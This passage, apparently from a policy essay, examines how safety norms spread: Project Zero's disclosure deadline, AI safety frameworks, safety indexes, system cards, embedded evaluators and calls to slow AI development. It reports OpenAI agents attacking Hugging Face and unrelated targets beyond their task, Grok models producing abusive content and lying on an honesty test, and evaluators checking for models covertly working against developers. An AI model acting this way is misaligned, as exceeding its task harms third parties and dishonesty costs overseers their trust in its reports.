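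In 2010 Microsoft proposed that researchers wait for a patch before disclosing a flaw, a policy it called "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Google proposed a hard 60-day deadline around the same time, according to CIO's *Microsoft blasts Google for baring Windows bugs before they're patched*. Others already used deadlines. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the computer maker HP, cut its limit from 180 days to 120 in March 2014, eWeek reported, but two months later it published a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer that it had held for more than 180 days.

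In the summer of 2014, Google started Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in popular software. The team gave every vendor 90 days to release a patch, and if the vendor missed the deadline, Google would publish the details of the flaw.

In January 2015, Google's deadline for disclosing a Windows flaw fell two days before the monthly update in which Microsoft planned to patch it. Microsoft asked Google to wait, but Google published anyway. Chris Betz, a senior director at Microsoft, wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" and that customers might suffer for it (eWeek, *Microsoft Blasts Google's Handling of Windows 8.1 Flaw Disclosure*). He also called on Google to make protecting customers "our collective primary goal" (The Next Web, 2015). Lemos (2015) reported in *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* that Google published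 unpatched flaws in Apple's products less than two weeks later.

Google kept the deadline but made it more flexible. From February 2015 it stopped publishing vulnerabilities on weekends and public holidays, and it gave vendors 14 more days if they would have a patch ready in that time. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, thought this should prevent cases like Microsoft's.

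In 2020 Google began waiting the full 90 days before publishing details of a flaw, even when the vendor patched it sooner. It hoped vendors would release patches early to give users time to install them, but saw no significant change. In 2021 it therefore allowed a separate 30 days for installation when a vendor meets the deadline, according to *Google project zero 30 day grace period security bugs*. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it publishes the vendor's name, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025).

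### Whether vendors met the deadline

By February 2015, vendors had fixed 154 flaws by Google's count, 85% of them within 90 days (Google, 2015). Of the 73 that Google had reported and vendors had fixed since 1 October 2014, 95% were fixed within 90 days. The second figure probably overstates how quickly vendors fixed flaws, because it leaves out those not yet fixed, and slow repairs were the most likely to be unfinished.

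A larger count covers about four and a half years, and AskWoody's *Google Project Zero* quotes it:

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,224 | 85.4% |
| Fixed in the 14-day grace period | 174 | 12.1% |
| Published without a patch | 36 | 2.5% |

Google describes this as 97.5% fixed under the deadline, which includes fixes made during the grace period. The share fixed within the original 90 days was about the same as in the first count in 2015, but very slow repairs had become rare. Willis (2020) reports that some flaws took more than six months to fix when Project Zero started, and that 97.7% were fixed under the deadline in 2019.

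These are Google's own figures, and they do not show how quickly vendors would have fixed the same flaws without a deadline. Google Project Zero (2019) offers some evidence that the deadline mattered. It reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years to flaws in the same product, and that another doubled the regularity of its security updates in response to the policy.

### Why the deadline worked without agreement

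The deadline was exact, so a vendor knew what day Google would publish. Google could easily tell whether the vendor had complied, since it had reported the flaw and could check the patch. It also applied the deadline to its own products, including Chrome and Android, which made it harder to dismiss the rule as a way to hurt competitors. It rarely made exceptions. Google Project Zero lists 10 extensions in 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

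In terms of the deterrence formula, vendors were almost certain to suffer the sanction if they missed the deadline and to avoid it if they met it. Google controlled the sanction, which was publication, so it did not need other critics to join in. A ninety-day deadline later became a common default among researchers outside Google.

Premise 3 is therefore wrong to require a *shared* standard. Microsoft rejected Google's rule and had a competing one, but vendors still met Google's deadline in most cases. The case fits a weaker premise, that someone must specify the standard before enforcing it. Google announced its deadline before it punished anyone. It also relied on a general norm that Microsoft accepted, that vendors should protect their customers by fixing dangerous flaws. The companies disagreed about how long a vendor could take and what should happen if it took longer. Vendors' objections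 then helped improve the details of Google's rule.

Besides damaging the vendor's reputation, publishing a security flaw could show attackers how to break into its products, so the vendor had to hurry to protect its customers. A researcher who calls a rival's safety tests inadequate has no comparable leverage.

An AI company could copy the method for flaws it can find in a rival's released model, such as a prompt that reliably gets around the model's safeguards. It could report the prompt to the rival, wait 90 days and publish it. But it could not do this for tests the rival had failed to run, because it would usually not know they had been skipped and would have no flaw to publish.

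### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders hope that a company can also spread a norm by example. Olson (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* that Amodei, the chief executive, has long said the company leads a "race to the top" on safety standards. The argument is that if a company behaves safely and still competes successfully, customers, recruits and officials will press its rivals to do the same. This resembles McAdams's competition to be heroic, with commercial rewards added.

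The argument also suits Anthropic, because it gives the company a moral reason to build powerful models. Olson writes that Anthropic expects its employees to believe the company must set an example on safety by building the most powerful systems possible.

Safety frameworks are the most prominent example of the race. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023.

| Developer | First safety framework | Months after Anthropic |
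|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 (draft), 23 (final) |
| Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | None by June 2026 | More than 32 |

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, cites Meta's 17-month delay as a reason not to rely on the race. He accepts that competition leads to some improvements, especially when customers notice that a model is unreliable. But he argues that pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. One careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster, so it matters how long the slowest company takes. Adler concludes that the race must be combined with a minimum standard that applies to everyone.

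### Why the frameworks spread

OpenAI published a framework with a similar structure only three months after Anthropic did, so imitation probably played some part. But the dates alone do not prove that the later companies were following Anthropic. METR, then called ARC Evals, had publicly argued for such policies in September 2023, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. OpenAI could have been responding to any of these.

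Government prompting better explains why Meta and xAI published frameworks. Both had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February, and xAI issued a draft the same month. A company that mainly wanted to copy Anthropic could have done so at any time in the previous 16 months. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit opened.

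A promise to governments did not always lead a developer to publish a framework, however. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) also signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published one by June 2026.

Fear of criticism is harder to isolate. It may help explain why Meta kept the promise and Mistral did not, because American developers get more attention from the safety researchers and journalists who might complain. The evidence of its effect is better for whistleblowing policies, which set out how staff can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. By July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it did so only after journalists revealed highly restrictive clauses that stopped people from disparaging the company.

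### Copying the document without the substance

Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had published a safety framework, but the institute writes that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. OpenAI's leadership could override its Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives.

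McAdams and Rasmusen's account of esteem would predict this. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a manager would obey a framework when a profitable launch was at stake, so companies have more reason to publish one than to give someone the power to enforce it.

A weak document can still be useful because it gives critics something definite to quote, and because California now requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. But a company that expects to be held to its framework has a reason to write one that is easy to obey.

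### Grades for AI companies

An outside organisation can state its own standard and publicly grade companies against it, as the Future of Life Institute has done since December 2024. In its first index, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower. The institute's Max Tegmark said the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

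For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays people who find flaws in its models. They grouped the indicators into six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. They used public documents, news reports and test results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. The institute converted these grades to numbers, averaged them within each area, and averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

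| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

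Most of the changes over the year are small, and some may have nothing to do with the companies' conduct. The 2025 edition had 33 indicators, and only four of its six reviewers also graded companies in July 2026. xAI's fall is harder to explain this way because it is so large. The reviewers criticised the company over reports that its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexual images of children.

### Whether companies changed what the index measured

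In July 2025 the institute also gave each company specific advice, which makes it possible to check what happened next.

| Advice in July 2025 | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic had published one. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details or related policies. xAI had not published one. |
| Z.ai and DeepSeek: publish a safety framework | Neither had done so. |
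| Meta and xAI: assess risks more thoroughly | Meta had run more internal and external tests. Reviewers still found "gaping holes" at xAI. |
| All companies: publish a concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | Reviewers found no credible plan at any company. |

Companies made the most progress on whistleblowing, where the advice was precise and easy to follow. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reports that Tegmark cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of improvement. But the index may not have caused this progress, because California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers and so gave companies a legal reason to review their policies at the same time.

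Practices that the institute praised did not always last, either. In 2025 it praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants to test whether a model helps people do dangerous biological work. In 2026 it found that no company had run such trials on the flagship model being assessed.

Axios reported that Tegmark cited the number of companies answering the survey as evidence that they care about the index. Five of eight companies answered in December 2025, and five of nine answered for the July 2026 edition. By then Meta had started taking part and xAI had stopped. Answering the survey counts towards a company's grade, so a company might answer without planning to change anything else.

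A developer that wants a better grade may not know how to get one. The institute publishes its indicators, but it lets each reviewer decide how to weight them and keeps individual grades confidential. A company can therefore see that publishing a whistleblowing policy should help, but not whether it would help more than an outside audit.

Companies can also reject the standard. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers like itself that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls. Axios noted that several reviewers are well-known advocates who are very worried about advanced AI. In the 2025 edition, the institute acknowledged that it was grading Chinese companies on practices, such as self-governance, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. A bad grade matters less to a company whose customers and officials do not share the reviewers' values.

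### The World Bank's business ranking

Governments responded much more strongly to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, which compared how easy each country's rules made it to start and run a company. India's government aimed for the top 50, and India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. But the Bank judged India by conditions in Delhi and Mumbai, so officials could improve the country's rank without changing much for businesses elsewhere.

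The ranking's influence also gave people a reason to manipulate it. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, concluded that staff had altered data under pressure from senior managers to lift China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition. When the data were altered, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. The Bank discontinued the ranking in September 2021.

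The Future of Life Institute depends on AI companies for much of its information, although they do not own it as governments own the World Bank. It cannot independently verify what the companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A developer might therefore improve the grade the institute gives it by describing its tests in more detail, without testing its models any better.

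## Public criticism between AI developers and what followed

The Future of Life Institute tells companies the criteria it will grade them on, but a researcher who criticises a rival company has no such list and has to appeal to an existing industry norm. Between July 2025 and December 2026, developers publicly pressed one another to publish a missing document, to produce better evidence about a model, and to slow down.

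### Grok 4's missing system card

In July 2025, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card. Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as developers that usually published one. According to Al-Sibai, Barak also wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" worsened users' emotional dependence.

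Marks went further, saying that Google and OpenAI "have issues" but at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found, whereas xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied this and said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, and Nolan reported that xAI did not answer questions about whether a card existed, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

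Hendrycks's reply is some evidence, by Hart's test, that he accepted a norm of testing. He defended xAI by saying it had run the tests, and did not question whether it should have to.

xAI reacted much faster to a different complaint. That same month an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler, and the company apologised within days. When it found similar behaviour in Grok 4, it changed the model's instructions and published the details. Anyone could see the offensive posts, and they embarrassed the company in front of its own users.

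xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, about six weeks after the release. The card was only a few pages long. It gave scores on tests of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, of honesty, and of willingness to refuse harmful requests. Marks had wondered which tests xAI ran, whether it ran them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Readers could now find out which tests xAI had run, but they had little way to judge how well it had run them. Scores published six weeks after a launch also do not show that the company had considered them beforehand. The practice did outlast the scandal, since xAI published a card with Grok 4.1 that November.

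The rivals' criticism may have contributed to this, but xAI was also under other pressure. Grok's antisemitic posts had drawn wide attention to its safety record. The EU's documentation and other duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. xAI was also finishing the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, which it published the same month. The timing fits any of these explanations.

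### Late and missing cards at Google and OpenAI

xAI's critics worked in an industry that did not follow the custom consistently. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, having described the release as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Both companies relied on parts of the norm that the custom leaves open: whether it covers previews, and which models count.

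Google's example weakened the demand for a card on the day of release. An xAI executive could reasonably have concluded from it that publishing a card weeks after launch was acceptable. xAI then did much the same, which was closer to what its rivals did than to what their researchers said everyone should do. Barak's employer had also released a model without a card three months earlier, which gave xAI's defenders an obvious retort.

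The demand that a developer publish something had better support. Google and OpenAI had both given reasons why their models were exceptions, which implied that there was a rule. Marks also acknowledged his rivals' lapses at the start, so nobody could accuse him of hiding them. At least one journalist, Nolan, noted the delays at Google and OpenAI but still described system cards as an industry standard.

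### Anthropic's evidence about AI research ability

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that Anthropic's tests were not good enough to rule out that a new model had reached a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Anthropic's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can do a certain amount of AI research on its own, because such a model might help build more dangerous successors. Anthropic therefore had to rule out that the new model had reached this level, but the industry had no established norm for how much evidence was enough.

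If a model that is dangerous in a particular way would certainly pass this kind of test, a model that fails is not dangerous in that way. A pass is harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and harmless models pass 10% of the time. A pass then raises the chance of danger to about 53%. But harmless models also improve, and once 90% of them pass, a pass raises the chance only to about 11%, so the developer can no longer rule out the danger and has learned almost nothing about whether it exists.

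When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it could no longer use its tests to rule out the next level of AI research ability, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. It relied instead on a survey of its employees, who had used the model and knew the work, but whose employer wanted to release it. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision about which safeguards the model needed, but thought that its system for making such decisions had broken down and that every other company's was worse.

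His last remark explains why a critic at OpenAI had less to support the criticism than xAI's critics did. Barak could name four companies that published system cards, whereas someone who objects to a staff survey has to show that a better method exists, and the company can reply that its evidence was the best available.

Outsiders later looked more closely at Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed the section of the company's February 2026 risk report on the dangers of automating AI research. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions and saw a draft of an internal review. Anthropic's argument still relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and another survey on how employees used its models. Brown's criticism may not have led to the review, because METR was already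 reviewing other Anthropic reports and Anthropic rewrote its framework that February.

METR later gave reasons to distrust staff surveys. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

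Nobody had settled who should decide whether Anthropic had crossed its own thresholds. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

### Amodei's definite request and his indefinite one

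On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the whole industry in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for concern. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic and wrote that every developer should act as if the attack had happened to it, so the essay did not present the attack as OpenAI's failure alone.

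He then asked each developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and training methods. Government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff in a similar way. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, whatever its rivals did.

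Amodei also asked for a slower pace. He wanted companies to take "adequate time" to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he said he did not mean halting training or technical progress. "Adequate" is as unclear here as in the Seoul promises. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, but did not say how much any company should slow down.

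The two requests were connected, because Amodei thought that embedded evaluators would make it possible to verify any later promise about pace.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both endorsed the essay within hours, Thomas reported. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk replied only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay, Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg preferred to let each company decide for itself.

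Critics could hold OpenAI to Altman's promise, but they could not hold anyone to the general endorsements of a slower pace, because nobody had said what pace would be too fast. Musk soon added, without breaking any promise, that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

### How the companies carried out the promise on evaluators

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish its risk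 assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate.

The hardest negotiations were about what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in a Reuters story that The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to their rivals.

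Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports and said it normally redacted only confidential information.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report.

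On 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The terms below also come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
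|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and how well its monitoring works | Sets its own priorities within that run |
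| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI had not given them the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Apollo Research describes its access as "scoped". OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the developers in general, including Anthropic, in a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

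The dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed on what "employee-like" meant. Employees at the same company can have very different access, and an evaluator might need to see more than most of them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published two weeks after the promises, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The promise was specific enough for critics to notice if OpenAI let nobody in, but too vague to settle whether six people with limited access for four months was enough.

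### Whether Amodei's example moved OpenAI

By the time OpenAI signed the agreements, it had other reasons to sign. In late September it had joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies voluntarily promised to use independent auditors or evaluators, and it cited the accord when it announced the pilots. The same week, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

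Altman's promise is better evidence of a rival's influence than the agreements are. He made it within hours of Amodei's essay, in nearly the same words, and before either the accord or the lawsuit. OpenAI already had a strong reason to invite outsiders in, because its own agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, but that does not explain why Altman promised this form of access on that day.

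Recruitment may also make companies copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic has hired many people who chose it because of some responsible practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. If so, researchers penalize a company by taking a job elsewhere, and the company learns which practice would have attracted them.

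Amodei is describing his own company's success, so his account needs independent support. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates name a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much recruits care about that practice. The method also suits specific practices that a candidate can name, such as letting in outside evaluators. If a candidate said she chose Anthropic because it develops AI at a better pace, a rival would not know what to change.

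### How fast Anthropic was moving

On 5 November, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's AI development was progressing, based on data and interviews from 12 August to 29 October. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered this estimate very uncertain.

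Infobae notes that METR's overall range for the speed-up was wider, at 1.3 to 3 times. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7 times.

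Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He also said the study had begun well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them, so it is not a result of Amodei's September promise.

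The study cannot show whether Amodei's call slowed anyone down. Nearly all the progress it measured came before the essay, and METR's work at Anthropic ended less than seven weeks afterward. Outsiders could still use the study as a baseline to judge a later slowdown if METR or someone else repeated the measurement.

### What companies released and delayed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases did not clearly break any norm. Amodei had said he did not want to stop progress, and a company can release models often while developing the next ones more slowly.

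On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also said that after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

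Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is small compared with the acceleration METR found. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and advanced at 1.9 times the old rate for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still average about 1.7 times the old rate. It would have to make no progress for almost 25 weeks to bring its average down to the old rate. This calculation overstates the effect of the delay, since Anthropic could continue other research while it delayed pretraining.

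The 14-day wait is also mild, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during it and safety research is exempt. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. Amodei described it as a small first step, and he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished three models in about four months, so a wait that long would often last until a newer model was ready.

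Outsiders would struggle to verify either measure. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October. The blog accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

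*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. Investors showed no sign of punishing the company for the delay. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, although index funds had to buy them that day and investors had known about a delay since October.

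### The cheaper request was also the clearer one

OpenAI matched Amodei's request for evaluators, but nobody matched his request for a slower pace. The first request was definite and the second vague, but that may not be why the responses differed, because the first was also much easier to meet. Four small teams take up researchers' time and may expose secrets or embarrassing results. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and its place among the leading developers.

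In the deterrence formula, a developer avoids a larger loss by complying when a norm is clearer, and gives up less by complying when the norm is less demanding. Either effect could explain why OpenAI promised evaluators but gave no date or limit for slowing down.

OpenAI could meet the request to let in outside evaluators whatever Google did, but slowing down would achieve less if Google kept going. Antitrust law also made it risky for the two companies to agree on a pace. The White House supported outside evaluators, while President Trump rejected a slowdown.

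In the negotiations over evaluators, both companies quickly promised access but became more cautious when they had to decide who could publish what. This suggests that the burden of complying mattered. But the original promise had also left publication rights open, so the negotiations don't help distinguish between the two explanations either.

Separating the effect of a demand's precision from that of its burden would require a demand that was precise but burdensome, or vague but easy to meet. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days comes closest to the first. It is precise, but without a law binding its rivals, even Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. This suggests that precision may not be enough when a demand is burdensome. The evidence is weak, since Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait, and its rivals had had only days to respond by early December.

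### What a few disputes can establish

Journalists notice a dispute when a well-known company is involved and somebody responds. They are less likely to hear about criticism that a company ignored, or about a private complaint that worked. The disputes they report therefore cannot show how often criticism succeeds, or whether it succeeds more often when the norm is clear.

Within hours of Amodei's public commitment, a rival promised to do the same, which is hard to dismiss as coincidence. But Amodei had committed his own company first and had blamed the whole industry, so this is better evidence that setting an example influences rivals than that criticism does. Criticism over Grok 4 was more direct, but xAI took six weeks to publish a model card and had several other reasons to do so.

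A researcher could study whether criticism speeds up the publication of system cards by recording when each frontier model and its card were released, and whether anyone at a rival company complained in between. If companies published cards sooner for models that drew complaints than for similar models that did not, that would be better evidence that criticism works. There is no comparable record for the pace of development, because the important dates are not public.

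## Company promises as a substitute for a shared standard

When a developer has already said what it will do, critics can hold it to that standard and need only show that it broke its promise. They can disagree with the developer and with each other about how dangerous AI is, as long as they agree that companies should keep their promises.

xAI made an unusually exact promise in the safety framework it published in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. She thinks dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks on its own. Anyone could compare the two numbers without an industry standard for honesty, so xAI had to argue about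 which models its promise covered. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. The company may have taken its threshold seriously by then, or it may have adjusted the model until it passed.

Few promises are this exact. Companies can also rewrite their promises, or avoid making any.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 did not say what would count as keeping them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, therefore had to write their own criteria. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats and whether it reported its models' limitations. They looked for answers in what the 16 signatories had published about themselves by the end of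 2024.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company might keep quiet about how it guards its weights because the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories mostly do not develop models, so the promise barely applied to their business. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies might have done the same things without them.

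Apple never agreed to the researchers' view of how much evidence was enough, so a critic who used the scores against Apple would have to defend that view. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

The White House clarified which models the promises covered when eight more companies joined in September 2023. It replaced the threshold of "the current industry frontier" with each company's own best model, so a company's new flagship model would be covered even if a rival already had a better one.

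### What outsiders could check after Seoul

The Seoul signatories made at least one promise that outsiders could check, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Gallagher counts xAI as six months late, because its February draft consisted largely of placeholders. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 organisations had published frameworks by October 2025. The signatories Mistral and Z.ai had still not published one.

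A critic can establish these lapses by checking for a document and its date. The only arguable point is whether xAI's draft counted. It is harder to show that a company broke a vague rule in the framework it later published.

Google's framework, for example, requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project, the watchdog group that published Gallagher's article, asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations still applied. It later said that further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. The rise in the score looks "material" in the ordinary sense of the word, but outsiders could not check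 whether the extra tests satisfied the framework.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. This promise might have forced it to pause while its competitors carried on, as the Brazilian magazine Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains.

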